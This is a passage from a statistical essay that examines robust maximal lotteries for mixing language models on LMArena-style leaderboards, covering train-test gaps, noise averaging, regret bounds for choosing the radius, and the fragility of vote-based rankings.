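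The theory does not settle whether a smaller gap means a better mixture. Khalaf and colleagues prove a limit on how far a score can change between two margin matrices, but that limit is the same for every mixture and every radius.

The gap could shrink as ρ grows for three reasons:

- The method no longer maximises the fitting score, so that score falls.
- The mixture follows chance results less closely, so its true score rises.
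- The mixture contains more models, which averages out some of the noise in the held-out votes.

Only a rise in the true score makes the mixture better.

### How far the fitting score fell

At ρ = 0, the fitting score is 50% by construction, so a 6-point gap means a held-out score of about 44%. In the January draft, the axis of Khalaf and colleagues' plot of held-out scores is marked every 2 points from 30% to 44%. It would probably have a mark at 46% if any curve had gone much above 45%, so the overall held-out score probably didn't rise by much more than a point from 44%.

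A drop in the fitting score therefore accounts for at least about 3 of the 4 points. If the held-out score stayed at 44%, the fitting score fell to about 46%. This is an inference from the marks on two plots, and it assumes that both show worst-opponent win rates. Khalaf and colleagues also describe the held-out results as a "robustness–accuracy trade-off", which supports this inference.

A drop of this size is plausible because nothing in the method keeps the overall score high at ρ = 1. A mixture's overall score can't be lower than the weighted average of its scores in the four languages, which is 44.9% for the ρ = 1 mixture on the full data. A fitting score of 46% is above that minimum.

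### A worse mixture with a smaller gap

Suppose two models are compared in 117 fitting votes and 29 test votes, and the better model's true win rate is 55%. One analyst picks whichever model won more of the fitting votes. Another ignores the votes and gives each model probability 1/2. The table shows each analyst's average results under the normal approximation used earlier.

| Choice | True score | Fitting score | Held-out score | Gap (points) |
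|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the fitting votes | 49.3% | 50.0% | 47.6% | 2.4 |
| Half of each model | 47.5% | 47.2% | 45.8% | 1.4 |

The half-and-half mixture can't overfit, because it wasn't fitted to any data. It has the smaller gap but is worse by 1.8 points. Ranking the two mixtures by held-out score therefore gives the correct order, but ranking them by gap reverses it.

With two models, hedging against chance lowers the average true score whenever the better model wins the fitting votes more than half the time. In this example it wins them 86% of the time, so moving a tenth of the probability to the model that lost them usually shifts probability to the worse model. This lowers the true score by about 0.4 points on average.

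Hedging can help when the best choice is a mixture. Suppose three models truly form a cycle, in which each beats the next 55% of the time. With 117 votes per pair, one model beats both others in the fitting votes about 36% of the time. The maximal lottery then gives that model all the probability, although its true score is 45%. An equal mixture of the three would have a true score of 50%.

So whether a looser fit improves the mixture depends partly on how common real cycles are. Bakshi and colleagues found little sign of them in Arena's pooled votes, which weakens the case for hedging against chance there. The case for hedging against a change in the group weights doesn't require a cycle in the pooled votes.

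### How a wider mixture averages out noise

A mixture's margin against an opponent is a weighted average of its models' margins, so the errors in those margins partly cancel. If every pair has $n$ votes and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the error for closely matched models is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

For a single model, the second factor is 1. For the four-model LMArena mixture at ρ = 1, it is

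$$\sqrt{0.363^2 + 0.297^2 + 0.274^2 + 0.067^2} \approx 0.55.$$

The mixture's noise against a given opponent is thus 55% of a single model's, so a single model would need 3.3 times as many votes per pair to match that precision. The noise ratio is lower against the mixture's own members (41% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance), because a model's margin against itself is always zero.

Less noise means a smaller test shortfall, because the strongest opponent benefits less from luck. Suppose four models are equally good and all the others are much worse. The next table compares one of the four, picked in advance, with an equal mixture of all four. Both have a true score of 50%.

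| Choice | Score on 117 votes per pair | Score on 29 votes per pair | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 45.9% | 41.8% | 4.1 |
| Equal mixture of four | 47.6% | 45.2% | 2.4 |

The wider mixture has a smaller gap and a held-out score 3.5 points higher, but users would be no better off with it. So held-out scores can also be misleading when one mixture is much wider than another. If the overall held-out score on LMArena stayed flat as ρ grew, the true score may have fallen.

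The wider mixture's real advantage is probably smaller than in this example. Some bootstrap samples at ρ = 0 already produce mixtures of several models, so the average noise factor there is below 1. The advantage also disappears when one opponent is clearly the strongest, because noise then rarely changes which opponent sets the score.

### What the worst-served groups gain

The main argument for robust lotteries is that they help people whom the pooled votes serve badly, and the held-out scores of the worst-served groups did rise with ρ. That rise is better evidence that the mixture improved than a smaller gap is, since the gap can shrink merely because the fitting score drops.

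However, noise averaging can produce such a gain. Holding out a fifth of the votes leaves about 21 test votes per pair in English, 4 in Polish, 3 in Russian and 2 in Chinese. In the earlier example of four equally good models, with three test votes per pair and one imaginary vote added to each side, one model alone would average 34.6% and the equal mixture 41.1%. The worst-served group would appear to gain 6.5 points even though it likes all four models equally. The full LMArena plot spans only about 14 points, so an effect of this size could account for much of the reported gain.

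The same effect may hide part of the loss to English speakers. With 21 test votes per pair, widening the mixture would raise the English score by nearly 4 points if the top models were equally good in English. The best-served groups' held-out scores still fell modestly, so their true loss could be larger than the plot shows, unless one model is so clearly ahead in English that noise hardly affects its score.

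Even on the full data, English speakers would prefer some single model to the ρ = 1 mixture in almost 55% of comparisons. Russian and Chinese would have to gain about 18 points on average to offset the losses in English and Polish, but their measured gains are smaller.

For languages, a service might avoid the trade-off, because it can detect a prompt's language before choosing a model and could use one mixture for Russian and another for English. But the Russian mixture would then depend on only about 14 votes per pair. A single robust mixture makes more sense for groups that a service can't or shouldn't identify, such as those defined by ethnicity or politics.

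### Smoothing and penalties

If chance results are the problem, stronger smoothing is a more direct remedy than a radius. Adding one imaginary vote to each side is right if every win rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely in advance, but models near the top of a leaderboard are usually more evenly matched than that. If their true win rates typically differ from 50% by about 10 points, the right amount is about 12 votes on each side. A 4–1 result then becomes 16–13, and its margin drops from 0.60 to 0.10.

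Unlike the radius, smoothing has the most effect where votes are scarce. With 12 imaginary votes on each side, a Chinese margin based on 8 fitting votes keeps 25% of its size, while an English margin based on 83 votes keeps 78%. An analyst could also shrink each language's margin towards the pair's overall margin instead of towards zero. That would remove much of the accidental disagreement between languages, and the radius would only have to cover the rest.

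Smoothing doesn't stop the mixture from jumping when two models are nearly tied, but the kind of penalty that Ma and colleagues use does. The penalty has to be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola. If κ measures this curvature, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the penalised mixtures for two matrices $A$ and $A'$, then

$$\|\pi - \pi'\| \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\big\|(A - A')\,\pi'\big\|_*,$$

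where the two norms measure the size of the change in the mixture and in its margins.

The proof starts from the fact that each mixture is optimal for its own matrix, so moving it slightly towards the other mixture gains nothing. Adding the two optimality conditions produces a term $d^\top A d$, with $d = \pi - \pi'$. This term is zero because $A$ is antisymmetric, which is also why a mixture ties with itself. The curvature of the penalty contributes at least $\kappa\|d\|^2$, and the change in the matrix contributes at most $\|(A - A')\pi'\|_*\,\|d\|$. Dividing by $\kappa\|d\|$ gives $\|d\| \le \|(A - A')\pi'\|_*/\kappa$. The right-hand side contains the errors in the mixture's own margins, so a mixture spread over many models also benefits from noise averaging here.

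Two models are enough to show what this stability costs. With a penalty of κ/2 times the sum of the squared probabilities, a model that leads its only rival by a margin $m$ gets probability

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{2\kappa},$$

up to a maximum of 1. An error in the margin therefore moves the mixture in proportion, until one model has all the probability. On 117 votes, the margin between close models has a standard deviation of about 0.09. At κ = 0.1, an error of that size moves the probability by 46 points, which is hardly stable. At κ = 0.5 it moves it by only 9 points, but a model that truly wins 60% of the time then gets just 70% of the probability, and the mixture's true score is 47%.

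A stronger penalty therefore has the same drawback as a larger radius. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, penalties up to κ = 0.01 did not significantly change how much an opponent could gain against the mixture, and stronger penalties made the results slightly worse. Unlike the penalty, the radius doesn't guarantee stability, because the robust lottery is still the solution of a linear program and can change abruptly.

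### Separating the explanations

The three explanations imply different patterns in the scores as the radius ρ grows, so researchers could distinguish them with the published LMArena votes. They would fit mixtures at several radii, using the three-way split described earlier, and report the fitting and held-out scores separately. They would calculate the held-out score once against the opponent chosen beforehand and once against the strongest opponent in the test votes.

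| Reason for the smaller gap | Fitting score | Held-out score, opponent found in the test votes | Held-out score, opponent chosen beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method gives up fitting score | Falls | Flat or falls | Flat or falls |
| The mixture follows chance less closely | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| The mixture averages out noise | Little change | Rises | Little change |

More than one explanation may be right, so the sizes of the changes matter as well as their directions. A rise that appears only when the researchers search the test votes for an opponent would suggest noise averaging.

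A second test could show how much of the gain for small groups is real. Researchers would repeatedly shuffle the language labels among the votes on each pair of models and rerun the whole analysis each time. Shuffling keeps the number of votes in each language the same but removes any real difference between languages. If the worst-served "language" still gained 6 points at ρ = 1, a 6-point gain with the real labels would be no evidence that the radius helps Russian or Chinese speakers, but a 12-point gain would be much more convincing.

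A simulation can measure the true score, which neither test can do. Researchers would choose true margins for each language, draw as many votes for each pair as LMArena has, fit the mixtures and calculate their exact scores from the chosen margins. The results would depend on those margins, so the simulation should cover a clear leader, several near ties and a real cycle, each with and without disagreement between languages. If the robust lottery had a higher true score than the plain one in the near-tie case without disagreement, that would support the claim that the radius reduces overfitting to chance results.

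## How large should the radius be?

Khalaf and colleagues show results for values of the radius ρ from 0 to 1, but they give a formula for choosing ρ only for the case where the analyst estimates the group shares from a finite sample of votes. For this case they prove a limit on regret, which they describe as "a theoretically principled way to select" ρ.

### The regret theorem

Suppose $n$ votes come at random from $K$ groups with true shares $w^\star$, and the analyst sees only the observed shares $w_0$. Khalaf and colleagues set the radius to

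$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{K}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

or to 1 if this is larger. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true shares then lie within the radius, and the robust lottery's regret is at most $4\rho$, measured as a margin.

The 80% of the LMArena data used for fitting has about 29,700 votes in four languages. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the two terms in the formula are 0.0116 and 0.0158, so the radius ρ is about 0.027. The limit on regret is then 0.11 as a margin, or about 5.5 percentage points of win rate. The other datasets with human votes are smaller, and the formula gives them larger radii, from 0.035 to 0.046.

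The proof has three steps. The first shows that the observed shares are probably close to the true ones. Each observed share has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{w^\star_k(1-w^\star_k)/n}$, so the sum of the absolute differences between observed and true shares is at most $\sqrt{K/n}$ on average. Replacing one vote changes this sum by at most $2/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far such a sum is likely to be from its average, then gives the second term of the formula.

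The second step shows that a small change in the shares can't change a score much. Write $v(p, w)$ for the worst margin of mixture $p$ at group weights $w$. Every margin lies between −1 and 1, so

$$|v(p,w) - v(p,w')| \le \sum_k |w_k - w'_k|.$$

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz bound.

The last step compares the robust lottery with $p^\star$, the maximal lottery for the true shares, whose worst margin under those shares is 0. If the true shares lie within the radius, the robust lottery's true worst margin is at least its guarantee, which is at least the guarantee of $p^\star$. The true shares and any weights the adversary can choose each differ from $w_0$ by at most $2\rho$ in total, so they differ from each other by at most $4\rho$. The guarantee of $p^\star$, and therefore the robust lottery's true worst margin, is at least $-4\rho$.

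### The plain lottery has a better bound

The same Lipschitz bound also applies to the plain maximal lottery, and there it gives a stronger result. Let $p_0$ be the maximal lottery for the observed shares. Its worst margin at those shares is 0, so

$$v(p_0, w^\star) \;\ge\; v(p_0, w_0) - \sum_k |w_{0,k} - w^\star_k| \;\ge\; -2\rho.$$

The plain and robust lotteries both have regret of at most $2\rho$. Khalaf and colleagues prove a looser limit of $4\rho$ for the robust lottery by comparing it with $p^\star$. Comparing it with $p_0$ instead gives $2\rho$, because the robust lottery's guarantee is at least as high as that of $p_0$, which never falls below $-2\rho$ within the radius.

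The radius can also be halved. The first step of the proof bounds the sum of the differences by ρ, and the total variation distance is half that sum, so a radius of ρ/2 is large enough to contain the true shares. The table shows the resulting limits for LMArena in points of win rate.

| Argument | Plain lottery | Robust lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Original proof | not covered | 5.5 |
| Comparison with the plain lottery | 2.7 | 2.7 |
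| The same, with half the radius | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The theorem thus gives no reason to think robustness reduces the regret caused by sampling error in the shares. It is also uninformative for large radii. When ρ is 0.25 or more, even a mixture that never wins would satisfy a regret bound of $4\rho$, yet the gap falls from 6 points to 2 over the whole range up to ρ = 1.

Even 1.4 points is pessimistic. With 29,700 independent votes, the observed LMArena shares would typically differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of 0.003, which could cost the plain lottery at most 0.3 points. (Real votes are less independent than this. If visitors cast five votes each, always in the same language, the distance would be a little over twice as large.)

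### The larger error is in the margins

The theorem assumes that the analyst knows every group's margins exactly, which leaves out most of the noise on LMArena. With 117 fitting votes per pair, the earlier bound for errors in the margins allowed up to 14 points of regret, ten times the 1.4 points for errors in the shares. Both bounds are loose, but errors in the margins probably do cause more regret than errors in the shares.

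A larger radius can increase exposure to noisy margins, because it lets the adversary put more weight on small groups. For closely matched models, the standard deviation of a margin is about 0.09 at the observed weights, but 0.35 if the adversary puts all the weight on Chinese, which has about 8 votes per pair in the fitting data.

Khalaf and colleagues mention that an ambiguity set could represent uncertainty about the margins themselves. In the simplest version, the adversary could move every margin up or down by as much as $\varepsilon$. With two models, the robust lottery would then give the leader the same probability as the earlier penalised mixture, with $\varepsilon$ in place of κ. This set would therefore also stop the mixture from jumping at a tie, but it would not necessarily improve the mixture. With 117 votes, $\varepsilon = 0.18$ covers the true margin about 95% of the time.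 If the better model truly wins 55% of the votes, the robust lottery with this $\varepsilon$ has an average true score of 48.8%, compared with 49.3% for picking the winner.

### Steadier results at a lower average

In the two-language example, with exact margins and random samples of 100 votes, the observed English share is within 10 points of the true share in about 95% of samples, so ρ = 0.1 is the right radius for 95% confidence. A limit on regret describes a bad case, so the table gives the average regret, in points of win rate, using a normal approximation.

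| True English share | Plain lottery | Robust lottery, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 45% | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The robust lottery is worse in every row. In the earlier version of this example, the same radius gained 1.6 points, but the observed share there was 10 points too high. Random sampling rarely produces such a large error in that direction, and in most other samples the hedge loses more points than it gains.

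The robust lottery's regret varies less across samples than the plain lottery's. With a true English share of 45%, the plain lottery loses 3 points in about one sample out of six and 0.9 points on average in the others. The robust lottery loses between 2.3 and 3 points in nearly nine samples out of ten.

A similar trade-off appears in general theory. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) studies how decisions perform on new data when an analyst adds a small amount of robustness, δ, which is unrelated to the confidence level above. The variance of the reward falls in proportion to δ. The average reward changes only by terms proportional to δ² and δ/n, where n is the number of data points, and these are much smaller when δ is small and n is large.

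Gotoh and colleagues illustrate this with a portfolio of ten industry funds, fitted to 50 months of returns. One robustness setting reduced the estimated variance on new data by 42% and the average utility by only 0.07%. No setting improved the average, so an analyst who looked only at the average would have chosen no robustness. In a second example, predicting breast cancer, a small amount of robustness improved the average by 1.1% and cut the variance by 33%. They also found that the usual 90% to 99% confidence sets were very conservative for the portfolio.

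The trade-off may be less favourable for mixtures of models. The theory requires a reward that is smooth and strictly concave, meaning that it curves downwards around its peak, so a small step away from the peak lowers the reward very little. A worst-opponent score is the lowest of several straight lines, and its peak is a corner. If the observed English share of 55% is correct in the two-language example, the robust lottery loses nothing up to ρ = 0.05, then 0.3 points at 0.06, 0.6 at 0.07 and 0.9 at 0.08. The loss grows almost linearly as soon as ρ passes 0.05.

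For a leaderboard, the spread between groups is a more useful measure than the variance of a single vote. Each vote is a win or a loss, so its variance is almost the same for any mixture that wins close to half the time. On the full LMArena data, raising ρ from 0 to 1 narrowed the range between languages from 20 points to 1.3 and lowered the vote-weighted average by 0.7 points. Noise exaggerates the initial range, so the improvement is smaller than it appears.

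Gotoh and colleagues recommend plotting the trade-off between average score and variance before choosing a setting. The analyst refits the decision at each setting on many bootstrap samples, scores it on the original data, and plots the average against the variance. A good setting lies just before the point where reducing the variance further makes the average much worse. Leaderboard operators could plot the overall win rate against the range of win rates across groups in the same way, preferably with held-out votes.

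### The critical radius

In some problems robustness also improves the average result, up to a point. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, simulated a market with ten assets and fitted portfolios to 30, 300 or 3,000 past returns. The goal combined the average loss with the average of the worst fifth of losses. The adversary could choose any distribution of returns within a given radius of the data, measured in Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Over 200 simulations, average performance on new data improved as the radius grew to a critical value, then got worse.

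With a very large radius, the portfolio approached an equal split between the ten assets, regardless of the data. A lottery at ρ = 1, by contrast, still uses the votes, but it serves whichever group has the lowest score.

Al Taha and Bitar (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, found that performance at large radii depends on which design a method turns into as the radius grows. They designed controllers for a simulated system with random disturbances, using 23 training runs each time. Every robust controller at first improved on the non-robust one as the radius grew. Several then deteriorated, and one became worse than the non-robust controller. Another matched the best possible controller, because at a large radius it turned into a standard design that happened to be optimal for those disturbances.

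For some problems, no radius helps. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025) tested ground-delay plans when airport capacity was 10% below the forecast. A small radius gave moderately better results on most of the dates tested, but on two dates the non-robust plan was slightly better than the robust one at every radius. In the two-language example, there is a critical radius if the English share is really 45%, but no radius helps if it is really 55%.

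The critical radius also depends on the amount of data. In the portfolio simulations, the best radius shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of observations. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a radius that shrinks faster than this soon has a negligible effect compared with the sampling noise, one that shrinks at this rate has an effect of about the same size as the noise, and one that shrinks more slowly has an effect that eventually dominates it. The radius given by the formula of Khalaf and colleagues shrinks at this rate. A fixed radius such as 0.1 doesn't shrink, so it makes sense only as protection against something that more votes can't fix, such as a change in the voters.

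### Keeping a promise or choosing well

A robust method produces a mixture and a guaranteed score, so there are two ways to judge it. Regret compares the mixture's true score with the best possible score. Out-of-sample disappointment is the amount by which the true score falls short of the guaranteed score. According to the survey, statisticians mostly use measures like regret, and operations researchers mostly use measures like out-of-sample disappointment.

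For a plain maximal lottery, regret and disappointment are equal because its promised score, 50%, is also the best possible score. They diverge as the radius grows. When the observed English share is 55% and the true share is 45%, the plain lottery has 3 points of each. At a radius of ρ = 0.3, the robust lottery's promised and actual scores are both 44%, so it has no disappointment, but its regret is 6 points.

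Theory gives much stronger support for the claim that a decision will achieve its promised score than for the claim that it is a good choice. If an ambiguity set contains the truth with 95% probability, then with at least that probability the true score is no worse than the promised one for every possible decision at once. For this to hold, the set must cover every important source of error. At ρ = 0.027 on LMArena, the robust lottery's promised score is at least 47.3%, while the plain lottery's held-out score is only about 44%. The set covers errors in the language shares, but most of this difference probably comes from noisy margins and from the search for the strongest opponent in the test votes.

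Results that seem to favor very large sets often concern how reliably a guarantee holds. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) recommends making the radius "as large as possible" to improve results on new data. It evaluates those results by comparing a probability on new samples with a prescribed confidence level. The optimal value also increased drastically with the radius, so the extra reliability came with a worse objective value.

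A set doesn't always have to contain the truth to produce good decisions. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) tested robust solutions to a knapsack problem, which asks for the cheapest selection of items that meets a requirement. The sets that gave good results on new data contained no training points, so their formal guarantees didn't apply. The only notable benefit of enlarging the sets was less variable performance.

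The right measure depends on the user. A company that advertises a minimum win rate should care about disappointment, while someone who just wants good answers should care about regret, because a modest but accurate promise doesn't make up for a worse model.

### Three ways to choose ρ

The radius should match the error that the analyst is worried about.

| Source of error | How to set ρ | Rough value for LMArena |
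|---|---|---|
| Random error in the group shares | From the sample size | 0.006 |
| A change in who votes | From past changes over the same length of time | At least 0.04 for three months, 0.17 for a year |
| Several errors together | From validation votes | Too few votes to tell |

The first method suits a mixture that will serve the same population that voted. The analyst can use the formula, but bootstrapping the shares is more accurate. The analyst resamples the votes many times, or the people if their identities are known, and sets the radius to the distance from the observed shares that covers 95% of the resampled ones. For the LMArena fitting votes, this radius is about 0.006 if the votes are independent, less than a quarter of the theorem's radius. With tens of thousands of votes, such a small radius will rarely change the mixture much. The method is more relevant for a survey with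 a few hundred participants, although the average results above suggest that hedging may not help even there.

The most natural way to choose ρ is to look at past changes in the group shares, because the method models shifts in those shares. The analyst decides how long the mixture will be in use, measures how far the shares moved over earlier periods of that length, and picks a radius that covers most of those moves. As described earlier, the English share of Arena prompts fell from over 80% to nearly 50% in 21 months. At a steady pace, that is more than 4 points in three months and about 17 points in a year. The total variation distance is never smaller than the change in any one share, so it would be at least this large over those periods.

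Khalaf and colleagues plot weekly language shares for LMArena, which an analyst could recompute from the released votes. With about 2,600 votes a week in the four languages, sampling noise alone would typically make two weeks differ by about 0.015. An analyst who took all the weekly movement for real change would set the radius too high. Comparing whole months, or subtracting the expected noise, would reduce this error.

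If the change has a clear direction, a ball around the observed shares provides some unneeded protection, because it guards equally against a rise and a fall in English. The analyst could center the set on a forecast instead. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee requires only that the set contain the true distribution with the stated probability, so the set need not be centered on the data. The analyst could also set limits on each language's share, such as 40% to 60% for English. The definition of a robust lottery allows any convex set of weights, and these limits keep the problem a linear program.

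Testing on held-out votes is the most direct way to choose the radius, since it measures performance without requiring a theory of the error. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tried two versions of this method on investment portfolios. In one, they fitted portfolios to 80% of the data at many radii and kept the radius that did best on the other 20%. In the other, they used five-fold cross-validation, averaged the five chosen radii and refitted the portfolio to all the data. Both versions tended to produce better portfolios than the non-robust method, and cross-validation did slightly better than the single split.

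A leaderboard would need a third part of the votes, not used for fitting or for choosing the radius, because the best of several validation scores is partly luck. The analyst should also choose the opponent before looking at the validation votes, or validation will tend to pick a large radius even when all the top models are equally good. To find a radius that helps after a change in voters, the analyst needs to fit on early votes, validate on later ones and test on the latest.

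The main obstacle is the number of votes. Suppose an analyst compares two mixtures $p$ and $p'$ against the same outside opponent, using the same $n$ votes per pair. For closely matched models, the standard error of the difference in win rate is about

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - p'_i)^2}.$$

The sampling error in the measured difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and the four-model mixture at ρ = 1 is 7 points with 29 validation votes per pair, and still 3 points with all 147. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,400 votes per pair, ten times as many as the LMArena data contain. When validation can't separate the candidates, it is better to choose the radius based on how much the voters are expected to change.

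Choosing the radius with the smallest train–test gap would be a mistake with any of these methods. On LMArena, the gap was smallest at ρ = 1, the largest radius available, so this rule would have led to that choice whether or not the mixture had improved. In the two-language example, the gap stayed at zero while the mixture got steadily worse.

A large enough set makes almost any promise safe, so researchers who calibrate promises look for the smallest radius that meets a target. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn fit portfolios to 50 bootstrap samples, test each on the data its sample left out, and take the smallest radius at which the promise holds in, for example, 90% of the samples. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also sets the radius by how often the promise holds, and widens the range of candidates only if none meets the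 target. An analyst who needs a dependable minimum win rate could choose ρ this way, but should report the mixture's regret in simulations alongside the promise, since this rule does nothing to keep regret low.

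## Do rankings and trained policies overfit votes too?

Rankings, rules that pick a model for each prompt, and language models trained on preferences can all learn from the same kind of votes as a maximal lottery, and all can fit chance results. How much they overfit depends largely on the number of votes per fitted parameter. A Bradley–Terry ranking of 23 models has 22 free scores, because only the differences between scores matter, and a mixture of 23 models has 22 free probabilities. A rule that adapts to the prompt has to learn a margin matrix for each kind of prompt, and a trained network can have billions of parameters.

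### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top of a leaderboard. Testing every small set of votes is impractical, since 57,477 votes contain 1.65 billion pairs. So their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, deletes the votes that contribute most, and fits the ranking again.

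The estimate comes from differentiating the Bradley–Terry fit. Let $x_n$ be a list with 1 for the first model in vote $n$, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. Let $y_n$ be 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and let $\hat p_n$ be the probability of a win that the ranking predicts. Without ties, a little extra weight on vote $n$ changes the scores at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial w_n} = (X^\top V X)^{-1}\, x_n\, (y_n - \hat p_n),$$

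where the rows of $X$ are the $x_n$ and the diagonal matrix $V$ holds the values $\hat p_n(1-\hat p_n)$. The last factor is the surprise in the vote. If the ranking gives a strong model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls on the scores 19 times as hard as a win. (In their first version, Huang and colleagues print an extra factor of $\hat p_n(1-\hat p_n)$, which does not arise from differentiating the fit.)

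The method refits the ranking after deleting the votes, so every reversal it reports is real. It can miss reversals that deleting a different set of votes would have caused. The table shows how many deletions were enough to replace the top model.

| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes deleted | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
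| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were upsets in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and to a StripedHyena model, ranked 45th. Without these losses, it moved from second place to first, ahead of another GPT-4 preview.

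The MT-bench ranking was much harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully written questions and expert judges explain the difference. I doubt the experts are the main reason, because MT-bench stayed far more stable than Chatbot Arena when AI models did the judging. MT-bench also compares only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude v1, come from different companies. Two previews of GPT-4 are likely to be much closer in quality, and Huang and colleagues find that rankings are easier to overturn when the scores are close.

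A lead that two votes can reverse is a statistical tie. In 2,000 close contests, chance typically changes a model's number of wins by about 22. But deleting a small share of the votes can also reverse a lead that is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose a model wins 50.5% of 100,000 votes against its only rival. Its lead is more than three standard errors from zero, yet deleting 1,001 of its wins, about 1% of the votes, would reverse the order.

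Deleting votes tests how stable the ranking is but doesn't measure how good the chosen model is. The top model can change without users losing much, because swapping two nearly tied models hardly affects the win rate.

A maximal lottery can be just as fragile. Suppose one model gets all the probability because it beats every rival in the fitting votes, but it beats the closest by only 61 to 56. Deleting six of those 61 wins, or 0.02% of the 29,700 LMArena fitting votes, would make it lose that matchup and no longer get all the probability. The lottery depends directly on the 117 votes between these two models, whereas a ranking also uses their results against other models.

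### Direct votes against pooled votes

Using results against other opponents to compare two models reduces noise but can introduce bias. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between two versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive, in log-odds, as Bradley–Terry predicts. People seem to judge near-copies on the few details that differ, so the better version wins more often than its results against other models would lead us to expect.

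To see how much this matters, they simulated a company that wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. The company can pool votes from comparisons with unrelated opponents and calculate the win rate from the scores, or it can use all its votes to compare the two versions directly. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points. The middle column uses the same pooled votes but corrects for the extra decisiveness.

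| Decisive votes | Pooled, Bradley–Terry | Pooled, corrected | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

More votes reduce the random error of the pooled estimate but leave a bias of about 2.5 points. Direct votes have no such bias and win at every budget. (The simulation ignores ties and treats the other models' scores and the correction as known, so the corrected column is optimistic.)

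The choice is different for a leaderboard, which already has votes on every pair. With 147 votes per pair, as in the LMArena data, each of the 23 models has about 3,200 votes in total. For two versions of one model, the direct estimate would have an error of about 4 points, while the pooled estimate, despite its bias, would have an error of only about 2.7. By the same calculation, the direct estimate would become more accurate than the pooled one somewhere between 300 and 350 votes per pair. Pooling has a larger advantage for unrelated models, which follow Bradley–Terry more closely.

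The maximal lottery thus makes no assumption about scores, but its margins are noisier. An analyst could compromise by smoothing each margin towards the win rate that the scores imply instead of towards 50%. Suppose one model beats another by four votes to one, and their scores imply a 55% win rate for the first model. Adding 24 imaginary votes split 55–45 gives an estimate of 59%, compared with 55% if the imaginary votes are split evenly. This would reduce noise without forcing the margins to fit a ranking exactly, so a well-supported cycle could remain.

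In the same study, Bakshi and colleagues compared two extensions of Bradley–Terry, one much more flexible than the other, on the 2025 Arena release. The simpler one adds six parameters that describe how similar two models' answers are. The other adds four parameters for each model, more than 200 in all, plus six for family relationships. The next table gives each extension's improvement over plain Bradley–Terry in thousandths of a unit of log loss per vote. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result.

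| Held-out votes | Six extra parameters | More than 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Random votes | +1.70 | +0.08 |
| Pairs of models absent from the fitting votes | +0.78 | −1.71 |
| Later votes | +1.25 | −1.02 |

The flexible model does slightly better than plain Bradley–Terry on randomly held-out votes but worse in the two harder tests, which is a typical sign of overfitting. Testing on a random split alone would not have shown this. Even the successful extension improves log loss by less than 0.2%, mostly because it predicts ties better.

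### A separate mixture for every prompt

Different models are good at different things, so a single mixture may do badly on some prompts. NashEval, Ma and colleagues' method, learns a mixture for each context, such as a prompt or a type of user. This makes the shortage of votes much worse, because people usually compare only two models on a given prompt, and the method has to predict nearly the whole margin matrix from votes on other prompts.

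Those predictions will have systematic errors, and a mixture fitted to them will inherit the errors. NashEval therefore corrects each prediction with the votes that people did cast. Let $\hat\mu$ be the predicted margin between two models on a prompt, $e$ the probability that somebody compares them there, and $Z$ the result, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The corrected value is

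$$\Gamma = \hat\mu + \frac{S}{e}\,(Z - \hat\mu),$$

where $S$ is 1 if the comparison took place and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the true margin is 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 and the chance of a comparison is 4 in 9. Without a comparison, $\Gamma$ stays at 0.2. A win raises it to 2.0 and a loss lowers it to −2.5. Both of these are outside the possible range for a margin, but the average of all three values, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.4. A second model learns the average for each kind of prompt, which smooths out the extreme values.

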